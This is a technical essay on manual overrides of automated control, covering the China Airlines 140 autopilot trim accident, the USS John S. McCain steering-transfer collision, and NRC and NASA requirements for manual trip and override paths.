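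The pilots could have seen that the stabilizer was moving, because two trim wheels with white stripes turned beside them and two indicators showed its position. But it was dark, and they were presumably watching the runway. The aircraft also had a sound, the "whooler", that warned of continuous trim movement, but it did not operate while an autopilot was engaged. Airbus had originally designed it to sound in automatic flight too. Britain's aviation authority asked for less noise during the last moments of an automatic landing, and Airbus went further by removing the sound from all flight under autopilot command. On flight 140, the stabilizer moved for about 19 seconds, and the Japanese commission thought a continuous warning would have made the crew check what the autopilot was doing.

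### What the disconnect button could still do

A button on each pilot's control wheel switched off both autopilots. If the first officer had pressed it just after 11:14:18, the stabilizer would have stopped near 5.3 degrees. He would have been flying a nearly trimmed aircraft a little above the descent path, with a working thumb switch.

Disconnecting the autopilot later stopped the stabilizer but did not move it back. The automatic trim had taken about 19 seconds to move it 7 degrees. If the thumb switch worked at the same rate, either pilot could have moved it all the way back in the 22 seconds between the disconnection and the captain's go-around thrust. The first officer may not have tried because the switch had done nothing the last three times. The captain used it intermittently and moved the stabilizer only 1.4 degrees in eight seconds, so he probably did not know how far out of trim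 the aircraft was.

The crew had two other ways to stop the trim. Turning a trim wheel by hand disconnects the automatic trim even with an autopilot engaged. They could also have left go-around mode by selecting another mode for both the vertical and the horizontal flight path. Until a pilot does that, pressing the button for LAND mode, which follows the radio beams down to the runway, does not end go-around mode. The investigators inferred that the crew had only pressed the LAND button.

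The investigators found no fault in the aircraft that contributed to the accident, so the manual controls were working. In the 737 MAX accidents, by contrast, the crews faced a faulty sensor.

### Why Airbus left two modes out

A force of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in every mode except go-around mode and the part of LAND mode below 400 feet. According to Airbus's flight manual, the override was there to protect pilots from an autopilot behaving abnormally. That is a good reason to let the pilot move the elevators, but it doesn't explain why the autopilot should stay engaged afterwards.

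The likely reason is that pilots use both modes close to the ground. LAND mode can land the aircraft in fog, with two autopilots engaged so that one can continue if the other fails. If a pilot bumped the column at 100 feet in fog and the autopilots disconnected, the crew would have to land by hand without seeing the runway. Airbus later allowed force to disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but only above 400 feet, which fits this explanation.

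According to the FAA, the designers also assumed that crews would not push or pull for long against an engaged autopilot. That is reasonable for a pilot who knows that the autopilot is on and what it is set to do, but Flight 140's captain may have known neither. He may also have believed, from his time flying Boeing 747s, that he could safely override the autopilot.

The manual did warn pilots that overriding the autopilot in these modes could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. But it presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, told pilots not to use it on one that was working properly, and gave them no way to tell the difference. It also described a "supervisory override", which let a pilot push on the column to help the autopilot join the descent path. A pilot who had used that safely could easily assume that pushing was safe throughout the approach.

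### Three earlier incidents

The crews of three other Airbus aircraft had got into the same situation and recovered.

On 1 March 1985, an A300 levelled off automatically at its selected altitude while the crew wanted to keep descending. They pushed the column, and the autopilot moved the stabilizer fully nose-up. When they added thrust to recover speed, the nose rose to 24 degrees. Airbus responded to the incident by introducing the disconnection by force described above, which the French authority approved in March 1988. This change would have helped in 1985, because the autopilot had been in altitude-hold mode, but it did not cover go-around mode.

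On 9 January 1989, an A300 captain approaching Helsinki triggered the go lever by mistake at about 860 feet, as the first officer later did at Nagoya. He also pushed the column while the autopilot trimmed nose-up, then disengaged the autopilot. When thrust increased, the aircraft pitched up to more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots. He recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand, which the Nagoya crew apparently never tried.

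The third incident happened at Moscow on 11 February 1991. An A310 crew started a go-around on the controllers' instructions and pushed the column to make the climb shallower. The stabilizer moved to 12 degrees nose-up. Near the selected altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode in which force on the column could disconnect it. The crew were still pushing, so it disconnected while the aircraft was badly out of trim and at high thrust. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled and dived four times before the crew regained control.

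An autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies force therefore has to do so early. If it disconnects within the first second, the aircraft is still in trim, but the autopilot at Moscow disconnected only after the stabilizer had moved to an extreme position.

### The modification China Airlines postponed

On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, which notified airlines of a modification to the flight control computers. With the modification, a force of more than 15 kilograms would also disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", one level below "Mandatory".

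China Airlines received the bulletin in July and decided to modify each computer the next time it needed repair. The airline could not do the work itself and had to send the computers to Singapore, while keeping enough spares for its six aircraft. It had some reason to expect that the computers would need repair before long, because it had sent eight of them for repair in 1992. But none broke down between the bulletin and the crash, so none was modified.

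The Singapore workshop began this work only in December 1993, less than five months before the accident, so even an airline that hurried would have had little time. Airbus issued the bulletin more than four years after the Helsinki incident and more than two years after the Moscow one. The commission criticised Airbus for the delay and for not explaining the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to see why the change mattered. It also criticised the French authority for not ordering the modification.

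The modification would very probably have prevented the accident. The crew engaged the autopilots at about 1,040 feet and disengaged them at 700, so the first officer pushed against them only while the aircraft was above the 400-foot limit.

Training might also have helped, but the two pilots' training differed. The first officer's simulator record from late 1992 has a tick beside an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around. Airbus said this exercise had been added after the Moscow incident. The captain had trained a few months earlier on another airline's simulator, using a checklist without the exercise. That simulator reportedly could not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

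### What the authorities ordered

A week after the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to make the modification, and the airline finished by early September. On 17 August, France ordered all operators to make it within 24 months. The FAA's order, which took effect on 2 November, gave American operators ten days to revise the flight manual and 60 days to modify the computers. Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory in December.

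The NTSB had gone further, recommending that enough force on the controls should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. It also wanted a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved, whatever had commanded the movement.

The NTSB was right to object to the altitude limit. The commission noted that on a modified A300, a crew who start a go-around at very low altitude and hold the nose down can still put the aircraft out of trim without disconnecting the autopilot. They have less height for recovery than flight 140 had. But removing the limit brings back the risk of an accidental disconnection during a landing in fog. An alert for stabilizer movement doesn't carry that risk, though crews may ignore it if it sounds too often.

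### Testing the autopilot rule

*Sec. 25.1329*, an earlier version of the US rule on airliner autopilots (14 CFR 25.1329), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", with a release control on each control wheel. The A300 had these controls, and the first officer disengaged the autopilots himself, but 31 seconds too late.

The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) also required protection against harmful interaction between connected components, but only when a malfunction caused it. On flight 140, the override and the automatic trim interacted disastrously while both worked as designed. Another paragraph required an indication of the autopilot's current mode. The captain read that indication correctly and told the first officer which mode was engaged, but neither pilot managed to get out of the mode.

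The FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System Requirements Harmonization and Technology Update* (1997) set up a review to modernise the rule and harmonise it with the European rule with the same section number. The FAA issued the revised rule in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

The new rule requires a quick disconnect for automatic thrust as well as for the autopilot, according to eCFR. The A300's autopilot would have met this requirement, and the aircraft also had a disconnect button for automatic thrust. A quick disconnect is necessary, but it works only if the crew realise they should use it.

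The 2006 rule's ban on creating a hazard when the crew apply an override force addresses this accident directly. The unmodified A300 would have violated it, since four crews had overridden the autopilot and ended up with a dangerously mis-set stabilizer. The modified A300 would probably still violate it below 400 feet. But the rule covers only new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so the A300s already flying depended on orders issued in 1994 and later.

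The override paragraph gives no maximum force, but the important factor in this accident was how the stabilizer moved while the first officer pushed. A force limit matters when a pilot is too weak to overcome the autopilot, and the first officer was strong enough. If the override had needed less force, he could have kept pushing with less effort and would have had less reason to suspect that something was wrong.

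Engineers would not have caught the problem by applying the limit on disturbances during a handover either, at least if they measured only the first moments. When the first officer disengaged the autopilots, the elevators moved slightly further nose-down and the pitch briefly decreased. The disconnection was smooth, but the stabilizer was still 7 degrees from where it had started.

A designer can satisfy the override paragraph by making force disconnect the autopilot, or by stopping the automatic trim for as long as the pilot pushes. Disconnection makes it clear who is flying, but the pilot is still pushing hard when the autopilot disconnects, as in the incident that ended in a 2.3-g upset. Freezing the trim keeps the autopilot available close to the ground and the stabilizer near its original setting. But the crew may not know the autopilot is still on, so this design needs a warning when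 their inputs conflict with it. Above 400 feet, disconnection is better because the crew have time to fly by hand. In the last few hundred feet of a landing in fog, freezing the trim is probably safer.

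## USS John S. McCain: an emergency override the crew misunderstood

The US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The captain had switched off the automatic steering 45 minutes earlier, and the ship's wheel, rudders and engines all worked. But control of the rudders had passed to the seat beside the helmsman's, and nobody on the bridge noticed for more than two minutes. Pressing a red button would have returned control to the helmsman, who thought the button did something else.

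### Five places to steer from

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's steering controls with Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which sailors operate largely through touch screens. Miller, Rose and colleagues report in a ProPublica investigation that the system was meant to let as few as three sailors navigate a destroyer from the bridge, where there had sometimes been a dozen or more.

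*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, describes the McCain's controls. Sailors could steer from five stations: the helm and the lee helm, which were next to each other on one console; a forward helm station; a bridge command and control station; and aft steering, an emergency station near the stern. The helmsman normally handled both the wheel and the throttles, but in busy waters the captain could give the throttles to the lee helm.

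Besides automatic steering, the system had two manual modes that matter here:

- In computer-assisted manual mode, the usual one, a sailor steers with a wheel or a touch screen, and a steering computer passes the order to the rudders.
- In backup manual mode, a sailor steers with the wheel at the helm or at aft steering, through analogue circuits that bypass the steering computer.

Backup manual mode is close to the cutout that 737 MAX pilots lacked, because it removes the computer from the manual path and leaves the wheel working. However, it also changed how control passed between stations. In computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering. In backup manual, the software continuously offered control to all the other stations, and any of them could take it without the helmsman's consent. Miller and colleagues explain that if an attack destroys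 the bridge, sailors elsewhere must be able to steer without waiting for an answer.

The captain preferred backup manual because he did not trust the computer. His engineers had reported "multiple and cascading failures regularly", and in August alone the system had issued 63 alerts. Most were about steering, and most were quickly fixed. He had discussed the system with two other captains, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. After another false alarm at about 04:35, he ordered backup manual. The decision was sensible given what he knew, but neither he nor the Navy clearly understood that the mode removed a safeguard.

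### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

At 05:18 the McCain was heading 230 degrees, roughly south-west, with its engines set for 20 knots. It was overtaking the Alnic MC, a 183-metre tanker doing about 9.6 knots on a nearly parallel course to the McCain's left. The helmsman was holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. He had steered the ship by himself only six times before. The captain saw that he was struggling to steer and manage the throttles at the same time, and at about 05:19 ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles.

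The McCain has two propeller shafts, and the crew had to transfer control of each one separately. At 05:20:39, before they had transferred the first, steering went to the lee helm and changed to computer-assisted mode. Nobody has established how this happened. The two helmsmen and their supervisor, a boatswain's mate, all denied touching anything that could have caused it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, so the Navy's investigators concluded that one of the sailors on watch must have done it.

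The rudders moved from the right to the centre, so the ship began to drift left. The helmsman tried the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. The table is based on the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017).

| Time | Event | Station holding the steering | Heading (degrees) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21:00 | Officer of the deck hears that steering is lost | Lee helm | 228.7 | 18.6 |
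| 05:22:00 | Crew change the lights to show a ship that can't manoeuvre | Lee helm | 216.3 | 18.4 |
| 05:22:40 | Port shaft slowing, starboard shaft still at full speed | Lee helm | 204.4 | 16.6 |
| 05:23:00 | Conning officer orders right rudder | Lee helm, then aft steering a second later | 194.5 | 15.8 |
| 05:23:24 | Lee helmsman matches the throttles | Helm, since 05:23:16 | 182.8 | 13.8 |
| 05:23:44 | Right rudder of 15 degrees has almost stopped the turn | Aft steering, since 05:23:27 | 177 | 11.8 |

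The bridge team treated the problem as a mechanical failure. They switched to the standby steering units for both rudders, which took about 15 seconds and made no difference because the original units were working. They also sent sailors to aft steering, and the first one arrived at 05:21:55.

Meanwhile the throttles had become a second problem. Until the transfer, the two shafts were "ganged", so moving one throttle on the screen moved both. The lee helm received control of the port shaft at 05:20:47, but the loss-of-steering report interrupted the transfer, and the lee helm did not receive control of the starboard shaft until 05:22:04. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the transfer cancelled the ganging, and the sailor taking over had to restore it manually. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to gang the throttles, but the investigators' analysis showed the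 shafts still working separately.

A second after control of the starboard shaft moved to the lee helm, the captain ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved the throttle on his screen, which lowered the order to the port shaft to 44 revolutions per minute but left the starboard shaft at 87. The stronger push on the right side turned the ship further left. Its heading had changed by about 13 degrees in the previous 64 seconds, and it changed by 33 in the next 80.

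The captain looked at the rudder indicator, which correctly showed zero, and could not understand why the ship was turning. The executive officer, his second in command, noticed that the ship was slowing less than it should, so the captain ordered 5 knots. Nobody compared the two shafts until more than a minute after the first order to slow down.

The tanker struck the McCain's left side at 05:23:58 and opened a hole 28 feet across. The collision crushed a sleeping compartment below the waterline, which probably flooded completely in less than a minute. All ten sailors who died were in that compartment. Neither ship had sounded the danger signal, and the Alnic MC's master had assumed a fast warship would pass ahead of him.

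### A left turn from aft steering

When aft steering took control, it briefly turned the rudders 33 degrees to the left, towards the tanker. In its report, the Navy blames the helmsman in aft steering for taking control without first checking his console, which was already set to 33 degrees left. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau instead attributes the movement to a steering test, after which the crew did not return the rudder to zero before changing mode.

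They may be describing the same event, since a test could have left the console at that setting. The timing is harder to reconcile. Singapore's account places the left rudder in aft steering's second period of control, from 05:23:27, but the recorded headings fit the first period better. The ship was turning left at about half a degree per second from 05:23:06 to 05:23:24, but by 05:23:44 the turn had nearly stopped. A large left rudder order after 05:23:27 should have made the turn faster.

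The NTSB found that the order was inadvertent and that it delayed the bridge team's attempt to turn away, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker. The order probably mattered less than the throttles, since it lasted only seconds and the ship had already turned 35 degrees by then.

The number of steering transfers is also uncertain. The Diplomat (2017) counts five in about two minutes. The Navy's timeline labels the transfer at 05:23:27 the fifth but lists only four. Since the Navy could not produce a complete list afterwards, it is no surprise that sailors in the dark lost track of who was steering.

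### What the red button did

The button was labelled "Emergency Override to Manual". Professional Mariner describes it as a large red button on the bridge controls that would have restored steering to the helm. The Singapore investigators describe one at aft steering that let the sailors there take control on their own. Both descriptions are consistent with the button giving control of the rudders, in backup manual mode, to the station where it is pressed, regardless of which station had control before.

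Pressing the emergency override button was the first step in the crew's procedure for a loss of steering. Paradies (2019), in *The Blame Root Cause*, used the NTSB's investigation to explain why they skipped it. The helmsman thought the button sent control to aft steering, and the other enlisted sailors on watch had learned the same thing in training. The officer of the deck thought it only put the steering into manual mode. She believed the steering was already in manual, so she considered the step complete.

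When she needed the button, her reason for not pressing it was out of date, because the transfer that took steering away from the helm at 05:20:39 had also taken it out of backup manual. The helmsman had a different reason to wait, because he misunderstood what the button did. If it had worked as he thought, pressing it at 05:21 would have transferred rudder control to an unoccupied station.

A factory emergency stop works well partly because nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. On the McCain, both people thought they knew the consequences and were wrong, so the button could not work that way. The label "Override to manual" may have added to the confusion, because it names a mode, as the officer assumed, and doesn't indicate that the person pressing the button will get control.

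### Did anyone press it?

Professional Mariner and Paradies both describe the NTSB's account but differ on whether anyone pressed the emergency override button. According to Professional Mariner, nobody did. Paradies writes that the helmsman pressed it late, meaning to send control to aft steering, and was surprised to find that his own wheel worked. The Navy's public report doesn't mention the button.

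The Navy's timeline shows the helm taking control in backup manual mode at 05:23:16. Pressing the button would have done this, but the helm could also have taken control through a menu, because aft steering had put the system into backup manual 15 seconds earlier. The helmsman had no reason to use the menu if he thought his wheel was broken, so Paradies's version is more likely. Professional Mariner may mean that nobody pressed the button when it would have mattered.

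By Paradies's account, the captain then ordered hard right rudder and the helmsman turned the wheel, but the ship had little time to respond. In the Navy's timeline, the helmsman had even less time, because aft steering took control back after 11 seconds and had control when the 15 degrees of right rudder came at 05:23:44. In either version, the late press could hardly have changed the outcome.

At 05:21 the ship was only about a degree off course and some 530 metres from the tanker. If the crew had pressed the override button then, the helmsman would have needed only the few degrees of right rudder he had been using before. The captain would also have had no steering failure to prompt his order to slow down, which exposed the separated throttles.

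It is less clear how long the crew could have waited. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports that the NTSB found the crew could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds beforehand. Paradies thinks there was almost no way to recover once the throttles were mismatched and the ship had turned. The recorded headings support him about the rudder, because right rudder nearly stopped the turn with 14 seconds left and the tanker still hit the ship.

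### A control that doesn't respond

On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches disabled the pilots' thumb switches. Nothing had disabled the McCain's wheel, but it had no effect when the helmsman turned it because the lee helmsman's station had control of the steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that steering was available at all times. The lee helmsman could have steered the ship from his screen if he had known he had control.

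A helmsman can't feel whether his wheel is broken or another station has control, but the two problems need different responses. If the wheel is broken, someone has to steer from another station, so sending sailors to the stern is correct. If another station has control, the helmsman has to take it back, and bringing in a third station makes things worse because it adds another person who might be steering. The McCain's crew carried out several of the right steps for broken steering, and these eventually produced a left turn that nobody on the bridge had ordered.

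Each helmsman's screen had a small box that named the station in control, in green text slightly larger than ordinary print. That might be enough in daylight, with nothing else to do, but at night, with ships on both sides, a helmsman who turns the wheel and gets no response will look at the rudder and the sea before reading a label. China Airlines 140's captain at least read his autopilot's mode correctly, but neither helmsman on the McCain noticed the change. A voice announcement, or a light on the wheel itself, would have been harder to miss.

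The crew could also have checked with each other. Asking the lee helmsman to look at his screen would have taken a few seconds, and the Navy criticised the senior officers for not questioning the helmsman's report. That criticism is fair, but it assumes somebody suspected that steering had been transferred, when the captain had ordered only the throttles moved.

A real fault can look the same at first. After a collision in the Houston Ship Channel, the NTSB traced a ship's loss of steering to a small switch that had probably failed in the bridge-wing tiller, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025). The board noted that crews in channels must respond immediately because other ships and shallow water are close by. They may not have time to work out whether the fault is in the wheel, the wiring or another station.

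A strong argument for the McCain's kind of button is that it gives the helm control whether a sailor at another station has taken the steering by mistake or a fault there is sending false commands. If the wheel had failed, the button would not help and the crew would need aft steering. Pressing the button and sending people to the stern at the same time covers both possibilities, provided that they don't take control until told to.

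The button's one serious weakness is that it doesn't lock control at the station that receives it. In backup manual, any station can take the rudders again, as aft steering did after 11 seconds. The Navy has a good reason to let aft steering do this, since the bridge may be on fire. The reason is much weaker for the lee helm, where the sailor sits within arm's reach of the helmsman and can ask for control. A safer rule would require both sailors to consent to transfers within the bridge and let only aft steering take control without consent.

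### What the Navy changed

The Navy's public report attributes the collision mainly to the crew's lack of skill and knowledge and their failure to follow the rules for avoiding collisions. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and so did the chief petty officer who was supposed to train sailors on the system, although his own training on it had lasted under an hour. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) instead attributes the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. The board also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

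A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the system had not played a major role. This is hard to accept, because the Navy's own investigators found that the Navy had not clearly told crews about the system's known weaknesses, and the manual on board was three years out of date. The lee helmsman and his supervisor had come from a cruiser without the system. Lack of sleep also made the crew's work harder, as the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24.

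The Navy took three kinds of action that bear on control of the ship.

**Mode rules.** Paradies reports that ships with this system were warned not to use manual mode, because steering could move to another station without the helmsman's permission. *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*, in Maritime Professional, lists seven NTSB recommendations, the first of which also calls for permanent guidance to these destroyers. If the McCain had been in computer-assisted mode, one mistaken touch could not have moved the steering. But the captain had left that mode because of the false alarms, so crews will keep following the rule only if they find the computer reliable. They will still need backup manual mode when the computer fails.

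In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones, starting in summer 2020. With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel when one is further forward, which addresses the throttle mismatch on the McCain. The levers don't address the steering transfer that came before it, for which the Navy is relying on simplified touch screens and the mode rules.

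The Navy planned to fit the new controls on newly built destroyers and on 32 existing ones over seven years, finishing in about 2026 or 2027. It is unclear whether the Navy has kept to this schedule, which would require converting four to five ships a year. It managed only three or four a year when it installed the original system, and at that pace the 32 ships would take eight to eleven years. In the meantime, sailors who move between destroyers may find different controls on each. According to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, the consoles and software already varied from ship to ship.

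**Training.** The Navy sent all its destroyers new instructions on avoiding an accidental loss of control and told Miller and colleagues that it had improved training throughout the fleet. The Singapore investigators reported that it also planned to give crews a course in bridge teamwork. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a later lesson sheet for sailors, covers perceived steering failures as well as real ones and uses the McCain as an example. However, one reader of Paradies's article claimed in a comment that a ship then receiving the system still had to go to sea with only a contractor's representative to teach the crew.

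Training matters most for the override button, because sailors rarely need it and can misunderstand it for years without finding out. Classroom explanations are easy to forget, so it is better to run a drill that moves the steering to another station without telling the helmsman, then has him press the button and feel the wheel start working again.

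## Nuclear plants and crewed spacecraft: rules that require a manual path

The McCain's crew had a working manual path and did not realise it. US rules for nuclear power plants and crewed spacecraft require designers to provide one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires that operators be able to shut down a reactor by hand, and its guidance covers where their switch connects to the circuit. NASA requires that astronauts be able to override their spacecraft's automation, with one exception.

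On the 737 MAX and the Airbuses, the automation did something harmful and the pilots had to stop it. In a nuclear plant, the greater worry is that the automation will fail to shut down the reactor when it should, and the operator will have to start the shutdown manually.

### How a reactor protection system works

A reactor protection system is an automated layer that shuts down, or "trips", a reactor when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. Designs vary, but a typical digital system on a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, works like this:

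1. Four separate channels measure the same quantity, each with its own sensor.
2. A computer in each channel compares the reading with the limit and votes for a trip if the reading is past it.
3. Voting computers order a trip if at least two channels agree.
4. The order opens the trip breakers, which are heavy switches in the power supply to the control rod drives. The drives need power to hold the rods above the core, so the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction.

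The reactor's two breakers are in series, so opening either one releases the control rods. The rods fall by their own weight and don't need the power that the breakers cut off. The 737 MAX also has two switches in series, but opening either one takes away the pilots' electric trim.

With the two-out-of-four vote, one sensor stuck at a high reading can't trip the reactor, and one dead sensor can't prevent a trip. The vote fails to trip the reactor when needed only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others, the chance of that is about 4 × (10⁻³)³, or four in a billion.

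### The same software in every channel

That figure assumes independent failures, but four computers running the same program share its mistakes. They also receive almost the same readings at the same moment, so an input that exposes a mistake in one channel will probably expose it in all four. If this common-cause failure blocked one trip in 100,000, it would be 2,500 times as likely as the triple failure.

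However, nobody could defend the figure of one in 100,000. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), usually called Branch Technical Position 7-19, states that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are. The applicant must instead look for possible failures and work out how each one it can't rule out would affect the plant.

A company can rule out a hidden defect by testing only if the tests cover every combination and every sequence of inputs, so only very simple devices can pass this way. A small device with 20 on/off inputs has about a million combinations, which a machine running 1,000 tests a second would finish in under 18 minutes. Testing every pair of successive combinations would take the same machine about 35 years.

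The company can also use different software or technology in different parts of the system. Each part must then be able to perform the safety function alone, and the NRC checks that the parts don't share power supplies, memory or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them together.

### Three documents on manual action

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 603, an engineering standard | Binding on newer plants through federal regulations | Manual controls in the control room for every automatic protective action |
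| Regulatory Guide 1.62 | A method the NRC accepts | As little shared equipment as possible between manual and automatic initiation |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19 | Criteria for NRC reviewers | Manual controls and displays that the same software failure is unlikely to disable |

The 1991 edition of IEEE 603 requires that operators can manually start each protective action separately in each division (an independent set of safety equipment). Doing so must take few movements and rely on as little equipment as possible, and a single failure must not disable the manual controls. The standard also requires controls for keeping the plant safe afterwards. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, at first about 6 percent of its full power, so operators have to keep cooling it.

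Plants with construction permits from before May 1999 may follow older rules. Many come under IEEE 279, an earlier standard that also requires a manual way to start each protective action. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote the original Regulatory Guide 1.62 in 1973 to explain how to comply with that standard.

Under the NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of that guide, the manual and automatic paths should preferably share only the final actuation devices and the equipment they operate. In a digital system, the manual controls should connect downstream of the computers' outputs. The NRC (2010) later issued the final revision.

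Under Branch Technical Position 7-19, operators of existing reactors need independent controls for five "critical safety functions" and independent displays that show when to use them. The functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, closing off the containment building, and keeping that building intact.

These controls do not have to be hardwired or meet the quality standards for safety equipment. This exemption is sensible because a simple device with different software can survive a fault in the main system. IEEE 603 still requires certain manual controls to be as good as the protection system. A safety-grade switch wired directly to the trip breakers should satisfy both rules.

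### Following the switch to the breakers

If a designer follows this guidance, the two paths meet at the breakers:

```
Automatic:  sensors → channel computers → voting computers ──┐

├──→ trip breakers → control rods
Manual:     switch in the control room ──────────────────────┘
```

Suppose the program contains a counter that overflows after a certain number of days and freezes the computer. Maintenance staff started all four channels together, so their computers freeze at the same time, each holding the last normal pressure reading. An hour later a steam valve shuts by accident and the pressure in the reactor rises past the limit, but no channel signals a trip.

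An operator watching a screen fed by those computers would see normal pressure, so the NRC asks for independent displays as well as independent controls. The operator sees the pressure rising on a separate gauge and turns the trip switch. The switch acts directly on the coils that release the breakers' latches, so the breakers open and the rods fall.

| Part | Needed for automatic trip | Needed for manual trip | State in this example |
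|---|---|---|---|
| Channel and voting computers | Yes | No | Failed |
| Independent pressure gauge | No | Yes, to alert the operator | Working |
| Trip switch and its wiring | No | Yes | Working |
| At least one trip breaker | Yes | Yes | Working |
| Control rods | Yes | Yes | Working |

If the designer had connected the switch to the channel computers as another input, turning it would have done nothing.

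Both paths use the same breakers and rods. If both breakers jammed, neither the computers nor the switch could trip the reactor, but cutting the power supply to the breakers would still drop the rods. Federal design criteria also require a second system that controls the reaction using a different principle. In pressurised-water reactors, this system adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

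The frozen computers may also be responsible for starting the emergency cooling, so the operator may have to start it by hand as well. The draft guide therefore calls for one switch that starts everything the automatic system would have started in a division, and separate controls for individual pumps and valves.

### When the software acts without cause

A shared software fault can also start a safety function when it isn't needed. This is closer to what happened with MCAS, but it is usually easier to notice because the instruments on a pump or valve show that it has moved. According to the NRC, operators may take longer to sort out a partial start combined with a false indication of success than a complete failure to start.

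Stopping a false protective action is harder than starting one that failed to start automatically, because the NRC wants a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, however it started. This is meant to prevent an operator from halting emergency cooling too soon. The draft guide does let operators intervene when a procedure directs them to, for example after they have verified that the action was false.

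When several systems can command the same pump, a priority module decides which command takes effect, and safety commands come first. This ranking protects the pump from a fault in the ordinary control system. But if the safety software sends a false command, the ranking could block an operator trying to correct it from an ordinary panel. A manual control for this situation presumably needs to rank at least as high as the software or connect downstream of the module.

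### Does the operator have enough time?

The NRC expects the switch regardless of the result of the time test, which determines whether a company may count on the operator as its defence against a particular software failure.

For protective actions that have no automatic control, the draft guide gives 30 minutes as the normal time for operators to analyse the problem and respond, unless the designer justifies a different figure. Branch Technical Position 7-19 sets no fixed time, but the company must use a human-factors evaluation (a study of how people perform the task) to show that the action is feasible and reliable. Operators also need written procedures, training and equipment they can reach under accident conditions.

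Suppose a slow leak would uncover the core in 40 minutes. If crews in a simulator take 3 minutes to notice it, 8 to diagnose it and 2 to start the pumps, they have 27 minutes to spare. If a different fault would damage the fuel within 20 seconds, the same crews couldn't prevent the damage, however good the switch is.

The company then needs another defence, usually an automatic one. Many plants already have a separate system for when the reactor should trip but doesn't. The NRC lets companies rely on this system if the same software fault can't disable it too.

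No backup is necessary if the failure adds little risk. In the strictest calculation of that risk, the company assumes that the software has failed. The failure is "not risk significant" if it then adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the chance of a large early release of radioactivity.

Suppose an event that needs the software occurs once in 10,000 years, and the remaining defences fail once in 200 times. The product is one in two million per year, which passes the core-damage test. For an event that occurs every year, the remaining defences would have to fail less than once in a million times, so a failure of the reactor trip will seldom pass. The company may assume a lower probability of software failure, but it has to justify the number, which is difficult for the reason the NRC gives.

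### NASA's exception

A reactor trip is meant to put the control rods in the core, whether an operator or the protection system starts it. An astronaut who takes over from a computer, however, has to keep flying the spacecraft, so the handover itself can be dangerous.

NASA's standard NASA-STD-8719.29 therefore requires that a crew be able to override "higher level software control and automation", such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless the transition to manual control would cause a catastrophic event.

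The exception covers cases where an override would be worse than no override. For example, giving a person control of the steering in the second after a capsule's escape rockets fire could destroy the capsule. A milder form of the problem occurred on the A310 at Moscow, when the autopilot disconnected with the stabilizer far out of trim.

But the exception depends only on the danger of the transition. If a false sensor reading is causing the automation to steer the spacecraft towards a crash, and the handover would probably also be fatal, the rule does not require an override, even though the crew would lose nothing by trying. A designer could also qualify for the exception by building a spacecraft that is very hard to take over. It would be better to treat a dangerous handover as a fault to fix first, for instance by having the automation keep the craft in a condition where a person can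 fly it.

NASA limits this loophole with a separate requirement that the crew be able to manually control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude. The only exemption is for the climb through the atmosphere, when the structural and thermal margins are too small for manual control to help. A designer therefore can't use the override exception to avoid providing manual control for a landing.

NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the version of Starship that SpaceX is developing to land astronauts on the Moon meets the manual control requirement, according to a March 2026 report by NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG). The inspector general warns that if they don't settle this before the critical design review, automation may become the only way to land, or SpaceX may have to make large changes late in the design. The report, which SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for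 Artemis HLS* quotes, describes the trend in this risk as worsening.

According to Startmag's *The Artemis program is delayed*, NASA waived the requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA already had years of experience with the cargo version, but it will have no similar experience with the lunar Starship.

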